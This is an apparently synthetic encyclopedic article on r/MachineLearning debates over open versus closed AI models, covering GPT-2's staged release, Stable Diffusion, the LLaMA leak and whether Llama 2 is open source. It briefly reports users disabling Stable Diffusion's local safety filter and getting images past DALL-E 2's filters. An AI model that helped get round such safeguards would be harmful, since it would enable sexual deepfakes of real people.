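# r/MachineLearning debates over open versus closed AI models

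## The forum, and how its quarrel over closed models began

r/MachineLearning is a discussion forum on the website Reddit where researchers, engineers and students talk about machine learning: new papers, software, conference results, news from the companies that build AI systems. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an undated directory entry, lists roughly 3.1 million members. Since 2019 they have argued, on and off, about whether the organisations that train AI models should publish them for anyone to download or keep them and offer access as a service. The argument took off with GPT-2, a text generator that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full.

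Anyone with a Reddit account can post. Posters customarily put a one-letter tag in square brackets in the title. AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning* explains the tags: R for a research paper, D for a discussion, P for the poster's own project and N for news. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and Reddit shows the better-liked ones nearer the top. A laboratory director's vote counts the same as a first-year student's. A high score means that the people who read a thread liked a remark, sometimes because it was funny, so it is a poor measure of what the forum's three million members think.

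*ruDALL-E model is open-source*, by Rybolos, is a fairly ordinary project post. It announced a Russian image generator from the bank Sberbank, which gave away a model with 1.3 billion parameters and offered the one with 12 billion only through its cloud service. In a copy of the page from January 2022, the sidebar directs beginners to other forums and lists past question sessions with some of the best-known people in the field, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton in 2014 and OpenAI's research team in January 2016. The top comment, at 15 points, admired a picture of the Grand Canyon. None of the five comments objected to the words "open-source" in the title, though what the term should mean for an AI model later became a quarrel of its own.

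### What there is to withhold

A trained model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model does its task well. The program is of little use without the weights. Anyone with both and enough hardware can run the model without permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behavior. In 2019, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write a review for a given star rating and product category.

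A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights and lets people use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can log requests, filter them or cut a customer off. OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way. Under gated release, the developer sends the weights to applicants it approves and must trust all of them not to pass the weights on. Meta released LLaMA this way in 2023, and the weights leaked. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

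A developer can combine any of these arrangements with staged release. Irene Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), describes staged release as releasing a system in steps over a set period and using the time between steps to watch for malicious use and study possible harms.

Machine-learning researchers had scientific reasons for expecting laboratories to release a model's weights. Toby Shevlane, who studied the GPT-2 affair for an Oxford doctorate, compares a researcher's code to a biologist's lab notebook in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. On this view, the best description of a model is the model itself, because other scientists can then check that it performs as its makers reported. If a laboratory published a striking result but withheld the weights, its colleagues had to take its word for the result.

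### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, the model Reddit's users would soon be arguing over. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find decent pages, OpenAI used those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's tally of votes.

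OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It said people might use the model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion.

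A day later, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated how long the field had to prepare. The first GPT had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so someone in a hurry would need about 80 GPUs for a month. Renting ten servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost around $50,000, and perhaps double that with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) concluded that the field had a couple of months to prepare, which he thought was good. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might build defences could not. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he answered that he did not know. By his account, most of the academic language researchers who reacted thought the model was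 nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity.

In May OpenAI turned the refusal into a schedule. It released the second-smallest of four versions and gave the two larger ones to selected partners in AI and security research. (It first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Then a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the full model on computing time that Google gave him free, and would publish it on July 1. He had put in some 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own. He invited people to talk him out of it, and after speaking with OpenAI staff and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he decided against publishing. He still held to most of his case for releasing GPT-2, but he thought that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and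 that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Leahy's *Addendum* rated his replica below even the smallest GPT-2 at generating text, although he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed differences in his training setup. Howard's dollar figure was a reasonable guess at the computing bill, but replicating the model also took know-how.

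By August 2019, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. None of them had published a full-size copy, but later that month two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did. After that, withholding the original could prevent only the harm it would add to what people could already do with the copy. Later debates call this added harm marginal risk.

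OpenAI released the full model on November 5 (Synced, 2019) and reported what it had learned in nine months. When its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

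That phrase does not prove that the fear was foolish, though people have since quoted it as proof. OpenAI wrote it on the day the full model came out, so its evidence on public use came from the smaller versions. It added that it could not be aware of all threats. Nine quiet months could mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that the delay worked, or that spammers had not got round to using it. The stronger reasons for releasing the model in November were the tiny gain in credibility and the ease of replication, which do not depend on whether anyone was caught misusing it.

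The episode was more successful as a precedent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares models, and the Allen Institute for AI both adopted staged releases that year. Even so, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Does a fake lose its power once everyone knows about it?

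The best statement of the case against OpenAI came from Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He noted that the decision had set off a debate on Twitter and Reddit. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019) divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses and atom bombs, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout. Deception, however, depends on the victim's ignorance. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Schoolchildren have now had Photoshop for decades, and society is still more or less intact. Zhang concludes that the way to disarm a deceptive technology is to make its powers as widely known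 as possible.

He also argued that open code lets researchers build on each other's work quickly and check extraordinary results, and that OpenAI's example might lead others to become less open. He thought GPT-2's samples were too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious actor, but he based this partly on a mistake. He had linked to the wrong page of samples, and in a correction he acknowledged that the raw output was much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories than he had written. He would accept a short delay for an especially worrying deceptive technology if OpenAI committed to a release date.

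The Gradient also published a reply by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Zelikman (2019) disputes the Photoshop comparison. He argues that people online mostly use pictures to support what they have written, so they can still rely on words if they stop trusting pictures, but have nothing to fall back on if they stop trusting words. He worried most about astroturfing, which is faking grassroots support with masses of invented comments. During the American fight over net neutrality, people could spot the fake comments because they followed almost the same template, but a text generator could write every one differently.

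The dispute is over whether people who know about a deceptive technology can protect themselves from it without giving up too much. Zelikman agreed that the public should know what such models can do. But a reader who knows that many comments are fake still does not know which ones are. He considered the ways of coping and disliked them all. Sites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but they would then live in echo chambers. They could also write at greater length than a machine could manage, but that would work only until the machines improved.

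Zelikman had the stronger case on this premise, and OpenAI's research that year supported him. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it built caught about 95% of the full model's output. The gap matters because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of a million genuine comments, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

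Zelikman expected a copy of the withheld model to be online within months, and he admitted that the governments and large companies with most to gain from such a model could build their own. He wanted the delay to put pressure on lawmakers, and he thought refusing indefinitely would do this better than setting a release date. His disagreement with Zhang was real but much narrower than their titles suggest. Both could accept a delay, and they differed over whether to announce when it would end.

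### From withheld weights to withheld methods

OpenAI withheld much more when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has nearly a hundred pages of exam scores, benchmarks and safety tests, but omits the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it, how its dataset was built and its training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and said it would give further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against transparency. Fortune (2023) reported that several people on Twitter suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI".

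Critics at the time often conflated two complaints, that outsiders could not run, alter or inspect a model whose weights were unreleased, and that they could not learn how it was made when the company did not publish its methods. GPT-2, in February 2019, drew mainly the first complaint, since OpenAI had described the architecture and the dataset recipe well enough for several groups to rebuild the model. GPT-4 drew both, and much of the anger was about methods. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), a widely shared Twitter thread, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic argued that nobody can judge which biases to expect, or where not to use the model, without knowing its training data, which publishing the weights would not have revealed. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Vice, for *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, that as a scientist she found it hard to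 rely on results she could not verify or replicate, an objection that applies to both weights and methods.

The safety argument for withholding weights also differs from the one for withholding technical details. Releasing weights gives a working tool to anyone with the hardware, including spammers. Publishing a parameter count doesn't help spammers, but it does help people with the money to train a rival model, so the safety case for hiding it has to be that having more such models, or having them sooner, would be dangerous. That case can be made, but a company protecting its lead would hide the count anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy comes from each motive. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, attributed all of it to commercial motives. Schmidt suspected that companies also hide training data to make copyright suits harder to bring.

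Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy on both grounds. "We were wrong", he told The Verge of the company's earlier openness, in remarks that Vice repeated. He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Less than two years later, his former colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said something close to the opposite. Asked about releasing weights in a question session elsewhere on Reddit, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, while its flagship models stayed closed. Anyone could download,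 run and fine-tune the gpt-oss models, but OpenAI did not publish their training data, so Schmidt's 2023 complaint applied to them as well.

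## Releases that cannot be recalled: Stable Diffusion and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and could not take it back, because people had copied the weights, and a copy works as well as the original without any further contact with the developer. After a release like this, the developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies, see what they do with them or repair a fault in them. A company that runs a closed model, by contrast, can replace a faulty version overnight.

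The limit on recalling a released model is more practical than legal. The developer may still have a copyright claim, and a court can still punish someone who uses a copy for fraud, but somebody has to find that person first, without logs to help. Two releases illustrate the problem. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI deliberately gave away an image generator, Stable Diffusion. In March 2023 Meta lost control of LLaMA, a language model it had meant only for researchers.

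### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into realistic pictures, that April, but kept the weights private. Users had to sign up, explain why they wanted access and wait, though OpenAI had dropped the waiting list by late September. OpenAI also removed offensive pictures from the training data, blocked prompts with explicit terms or famous names, screened the results and suspended users who kept trying. Later that year, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that they knew of no clear case of anyone using it to make particularly offensive pictures. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues reported in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that researchers had later got some sexual images past the filters, though they also wrote that they knew of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2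 against particular people.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the model's weights only to researchers, who needed approval to download them from Hugging Face. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The company opened the release to the public on August 22, but Casper and colleagues noted that the weights had leaked a few days earlier.

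Training Stable Diffusion occupied a cluster of 4,000 data-centre processors for about a month, but running it took only one gaming graphics card. The model fit in the card's own memory, which let it run quickly. Its weights came to about 4.2 gigabytes, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes. The model also needs much less computation than one that processes every pixel at every step, because it removes noise step by step from a compressed version of the image and expands it to full size only at the end. A home computer could produce a picture 512 pixels square in a few seconds.

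The programmer Simon Willison was delighted by Stable Diffusion. People could build on it without asking Stability AI first, and his *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) described what they had made in the first six days, including a Photoshop plugin and a way of turning a crude sketch into a finished painting.

Users could also remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter without asking permission. Stability AI had released the model with a classifier meant to catch unwanted pictures, under a licence that listed forbidden uses. The classifier ran on the user's computer, so anyone could switch it off with a small edit to the code, whereas OpenAI ran DALL-E 2's filters on its own computers, where users could not change them.

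### Sexual images of real people

The main harm Casper and his two co-authors expected was that people would use Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of particular individuals, to blackmail or harass them. They expected this to get easier as the pictures improved and graphical interfaces appeared. DreamBooth could already train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photographs, and Reddit had by then banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography. They conceded that such image generators were probably inevitable, but thought that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. They also blamed OpenAI for showing that such a generator could be built and publishing many of the details.

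Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had given TechCrunch a similar warning that summer. By November, he wrote in *Unstable Diffusion* (Gupta, 2022) that some of the worst fears had come true, after users had gathered on a chat server to produce sexual images and share tips on avoiding the safety controls.

That month Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering sexual pictures out of the training data. When hardmaru posted it to r/MachineLearning, the longest argument was over whether a popular graphical interface for the model counted as open source. Commenters also argued about censorship. Two pointed out that the company had been open about censoring sexual content. Another, hadaev, thought the complaints overdone and blamed a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt, for the model's poorer imitations of artists. A fourth, sam__izdat, attributed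 the filtering to pressure from companies and legislators, and suspected that it had also removed some of the better training data. None of them mentioned the people such pictures might depict. This is a single thread with a few dozen comments, so it is weak evidence of what the forum's members thought of deepfakes.

The filtering seems to have worked, though less well than the raw counts suggest. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai, the main website for sharing altered image models. They found 37,075 variants of version 1 tagged for sexual content and only 186 of version 2. But version 2 was unpopular for all uses, so the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants is a better measure. Version 1 had 49 sexual variants for every 100 ordinary ones, and version 2 had 20. The figure rose to 69 for SDXL, the 2023 successor, which Stability AI appears to have trained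 on sexual images again. Version 2 also could not replace version 1, because people who disliked the new model kept the old one.

An attempt to withdraw the old model went no better. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public collection of web images behind Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models". In August 2024 the company Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, took version 1.5 off Hugging Face, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. Runway described this as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model. A Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a notice advising others to use a different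 copy. Around the end of the year version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on the same site. (One machine can download a model many times, so this is not a count of people.)

That last figure comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), who also made the fullest count of downloadable deepfake models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRAs, small add-on files that fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Some makers reported needing only 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a single graphics card. In a separate, hand-labelled sample, 96% of the 2,083 deepfake models depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

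These are counts of tools, and nobody can count the pictures that people make with them at home. A person can use a celebrity model for an innocent picture, and only 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", though Civitai's rules against suggestive pictures of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid the tag. People also made deepfake models from Flux, an open-weight generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the Flux variants they examined were deepfake models, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants.

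*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images for them. It identifies 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, 55.8% of which showed someone who was not a celebrity. Cui, Wu and Zhang used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each item, and attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The detector will have made mistakes, and users of other sites may prefer other tools. Still, the Stable Diffusion family, which first appeared in 2022, was the leading source of such images on this board in 2026.

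Deleting the add-ons, like deleting the base model, has largely failed to keep people from downloading them. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. That July, 404 Media reported that Civitai users had copied over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. On the 4chan board, nearly all the links to sexual models led to one archive site. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

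Closed models can cause this kind of harm too. In late December 2025, people used the image editor in Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Keeping the weights private did not protect anyone while xAI's controls were too weak, but xAI could still change the editor for every user at once, which nobody can do for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

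### The LLaMA leak, step by step

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta presented the smaller models as useful to researchers without much computing equipment (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories applied through a form. Meta reviewed them case by case and gave those it approved a download link and a licence for non-commercial research.

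A week later, on March 3, someone posted the models on 4chan as a torrent. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then submitted a pull request, a change any user can propose, to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change would add the torrent beside the application form, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process.

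The programmer shawwn described what happened next in an interview with The Verge, whose transcript he published. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but he found the leaker's personal download link, accidentally included among the files that had already arrived. The link still worked, so he downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta's servers and posted instructions on Twitter for doing the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Starting at about two in the morning, he spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that does not charge for downloads.

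Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it stood by its way of releasing models. It was also sending takedown requests. In a March 20 notice, Meta (2023) claimed that shawwn's GitHub repository and most or all of other users' copies of it infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. That made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not remove the torrent or the files people had already downloaded.

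By then people were running LLaMA on ordinary machines. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) reported running the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop and said someone else had got LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card. People with such set-ups had practical questions, which were not always welcome on r/MachineLearning. During the argument over the graphical interface in the Stable Diffusion thread, sam__izdat had told another user that this was "not a tech support subreddit". Image-makers already had r/StableDiffusion, and from March 2023 people running language models at home had r/LocalLLaMA.

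Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They put a demonstration online but held back the trained weights while they talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. They soon took the demonstration down because it gave false and troubling answers and its cost was rising. They could do so because it ran on a server they controlled.

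### What the gate could have prevented

The more researchers are approved to receive a model's weights, the more likely a leak becomes. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% for a hundred recipients and 37% for a thousand.

Stricter vetting would have lowered both numbers and might have given Meta months instead of a week. Personal download links could deter leakers, since shawwn expected Meta to identify this one easily, but identifying a leaker does not undo the leak. Vetting also could not control what approved recipients did with the model. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, turned it into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech.

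After the leak, the licence mostly restrained people who would have behaved well anyway. *Runaway LLaMA* made this point about Alpaca, noting that the Stanford team waited for Meta while anyone with bad intentions could use the torrent.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on June 6, 2023. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through a programming interface, or in a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. Either would have prevented this leak, because no outsider would have had the weights. But researchers could then have examined and altered the model only in the ways Meta allowed.

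### Spam and scrutiny

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", as quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or money, and a language model could write a different message for each victim. When the senators tested this by requesting a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, LLaMA wrote it but ChatGPT refused.

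Shawwn expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He thought it was hard to use a language model for evil because doing so takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. But a few skilled people can supply many unskilled ones, as happened on the 4chan board. Most people there could not make the images they wanted, so they asked the few who could, and the most prolific of them produced 780 items.

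Ladish's forecast of a wave of spam from LLaMA is much harder to check than the one about sexual images. Public websites list deepfake models under their targets' names and count the downloads, but a phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and a spammer running LLaMA at home leaves no record with Meta. In June 2023 the senators cited people using LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations, but wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting it. They also noted that criminals had already used ChatGPT, a closed model, for phishing and fraud. So even a clear rise in machine-written spam would not show how much of it was due to the leak. The forecast remains unproven, but the lack of proof is only weak evidence against it.

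Supporters of open release also predicted that outsiders with full access would find faults that a developer and its partners would miss, as Fortune (2023) reported in the week of the leak. The senators themselves called this argument compelling. The discovery in LAION-5B supports the prediction, at least for training data. The Stanford investigators could search the dataset because LAION had published it, and they could not have searched a company's private dataset in the same way. But finding a fault only improves safety if someone can then fix it. LAION released a cleaned-up version of the dataset in August 2024, but this did not change the existing copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

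## Whether Llama 2 was open source

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, four months after the first LLaMA leaked. Meta had reserved its earlier language models for researchers, but anyone who gave contact details and accepted a licence could download Llama 2's weights, and nearly any company could build products on them. Mark Zuckerberg described the release as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asked Meta to correct that description.

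### The argument from the licence

The OSI argues that Llama 2 is not open source because something is open source only if its licence lets everyone use it for any purpose, and Llama 2's licence does not.

The first premise comes from the Open Source Definition, ten conditions for software licences that grew out of the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system. It requires more than letting people read the code. Under point 5, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Under point 6, it must not keep anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that the aim was for as many different people as possible to contribute, including companies. The rule is strict enough that a licence may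 remind users of export laws but may not make those laws part of its own terms.

The second premise is clear from Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs a separate licence, "which Meta may grant to you in its sole discretion". In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) named some likely targets: Snapchat, which had reached 750 million users that year, and TikTok, which forecasters expected to reach 834 million. Only the figure for June 2023 counts, so a start-up that passes 700 million later keeps its rights, and the clause in effect restricts only companies that were already Meta's largest rivals that summer.

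Meta also restricted what people may do with the model. Many of the forbidden uses are crimes anyway, but the list also covers whole fields, including military work, the operation of critical infrastructure and anything related to "regulated/controlled substances" that risks bodily harm. The last of these might cover a program that helped a hospital manage its morphine. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that such uses could be very good for society, and that nobody can tell in advance which will be. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence ruled them out. The OSI even objected to the rule that users must obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

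Another clause forbids using Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". The OSI did not mention this clause in 2023, but it also violates point 6 because it restricts a purpose. It is the commercial restriction most likely to affect an ordinary reader of r/MachineLearning, since a graduate student might well want to train another company's model on Llama 2's answers but would not have 700 million users. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, found such clauses funny. He pointed out in Interconnects' *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* that companies train on whatever they find on the internet because it is accessible, then forbid others to train on those companies' own accessible models.

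Llama 2 failed on both points, and either would have been enough to disqualify it as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) concluded that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Later versions of Llama did not qualify either. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI objected that the Llama 3 licences kept the old restrictions and added one that shut out people in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still has the threshold of 700 million users.

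### Objections to the software definition

Since anyone can check the licence, the serious objections are to the first premise. One is that the definition was made for source code, and weights, which nobody writes or can read, are not source code. A participant on the OSI's forum, in *Case-in-Point*, thought Zuckerberg might have this in mind, and added that in some countries copyright does not cover the results of AI training. The OSI itself had hedged in 2023, writing "even assuming the term can be validly applied" to a language model.

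This objection is right about some of the ten points. Point 2 requires source code, and it is unclear what that would mean for a file of numbers. But points 5 and 6 are about who may use something and for what purpose, which applies to models as much as to software. Meta's licence also places the same restrictions on ordinary software, including the code for running and fine-tuning the model. So even if the definition does not apply to weights, it does apply to Llama 2's code, which was not open source.

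Another objection is that the meaning of "open source" has changed. Dictionaries follow usage, so if enough people use a term loosely, the loose sense becomes one of its meanings. People in machine learning had been calling any downloadable model open source, a habit Lambert called "open-source as vibes". He also quoted a writer who observed that most developers still call the database MongoDB open source, although its makers moved it to a licence that the OSI rejects.

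That is a fair point about language, but a weak defence of Meta. The company benefits from using "open source" loosely because the strict sense has a good reputation. The label may also carry legal advantages in Europe, where the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations, and Willison found it credible that this was part of Meta's reason for using the term. The loose sense also leaves people without a word for the freedoms that Llama 2's users lacked. Since "open-weight" already covers the loose sense, people lose nothing by keeping "open source" for the strict one.

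Many people thought the label mattered less than the fact that a good model was now free to nearly everyone. Amanda Brock, who runs the British trade body OpenUK, said the licence was not OSI-approved but called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology", according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*. Lambert thought Llama 2 was not fully open source, but he also considered its release the biggest moment of the year in open-source AI. They were right that the release was useful, but that did not make the "open source" label accurate. The OSI began its own complaint by welcoming Meta's decision to lower the barriers.

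Lambert objected less to the licence than to how little Meta had said about Llama 2's training data. Without that information, nobody outside the company could reproduce the model, and everyone building on it depended on Meta to make the next one. The Open Source Definition did not address this problem because it was written without training data in mind.

### What the 2024 definition requires

In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. It defines an open-source AI system as one that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. This requirement alone would exclude Llama 2. The new part is a list of what a developer must provide so that people can exercise these freedoms. The OSI calls this the "preferred form" for making modifications, an idea it took from point 2 of the software definition.

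The developer must publish the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data. The software definition has never required programmers to give away their compilers, the tools that turn source code into a working program. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the difference is that compilers are standardised and training code is not.

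For data, the developer has to provide information detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This means describing all the data, where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it, and listing whatever other people could get for themselves, even if they would have to pay. Data that the developer cannot legally share, such as patients' records, may stay private if the description is thorough. The OSI's example is a hospital that builds a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. (The definition asks only for a list of public data. The answers to questions go further, and say that a developer must share any data it has the right to share.)

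The OSI gave legal and practical reasons for requiring only information about training data, not the data itself. Laws that allow a company to train on a text often do not allow it to share the text, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The OSI argued that if open-source AI could use only data that anyone may redistribute, it would be confined to a tiny niche while closed developers trained without that limit.

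### Why some critics want the data itself

Security researcher Schneier (2024) called the definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition of open source that allows secret data makes no sense. A critic on a Debian mailing list, quoted by Slashdot, warned of a "data barrier" that would protect the original developer's monopoly because nobody else could reproduce the model.

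The OSI answered that people program the Linux kernel and can reliably rebuild it from its source, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, which even its makers struggle to repeat exactly. The fullest version of the argument is in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread that juliaferraioli started on the OSI's forum earlier in 2024. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, wrote there that Debian rebuilds software to check it before passing it on, but nobody rebuilds a model from scratch just for that. Retraining is expensive and gives a slightly different model each time. People fine-tune the weights instead. In reply, juliaferraioli wrote that people may well want to rebuild models later, and that a rebuilt model need not be identical as long as it gives statistically equivalent results.

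Maffulli also cited Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, as an awkward case for requiring open-source AI to have available data. Pythia was about as well documented as any model family, and its training data, a collection called the Pile, was public until its hosts took it down after a copyright complaint. Under that requirement, Pythia would have stopped being open source that day, although its weights hadn't changed. One of juliaferraioli's allies answered that a software project would also be in serious trouble if somebody removed its source code. Another participant linked to a processed copy of the data that was still online.

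Much of this debate depends on what counts as modifying a model. In *open weights open source*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a commenter argued that the preferred form for modifying a model is the weights themselves, plus code for fine-tuning. The commenter added that training a similar model from scratch is "wildly more expensive" and isn't modification anyway. The reply was that a programmer who spends $100,000 compiling a program cannot then call the compiled file open source. This answers the point about expense well, but the analogy is weaker because programmers rarely choose to edit compiled files, whereas people often fine-tune weights and prefer to do so.

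People can modify a model extensively with only its weights, so the OSI may be asking for too much if modification is the only goal. A critic cited in slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) made that complaint, saying that people had produced thousands of Llama variants without any training code and that none of the leading commercial releases met the definition. But the OSI also promises the freedom to study a system, and here the critics who want the training data released have a stronger case. Finding out whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it requires searching the data, because a description will rarely give the answer.

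Other free-software groups were less certain. According to the same slides, the Free Software Foundation would call a medical system trained on private records nonfree, but thought using it "could be ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not know whether respecting users' rights required public training data, and expected that finding a reasonable answer would take at least a decade.

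### Harder cases than Llama 2

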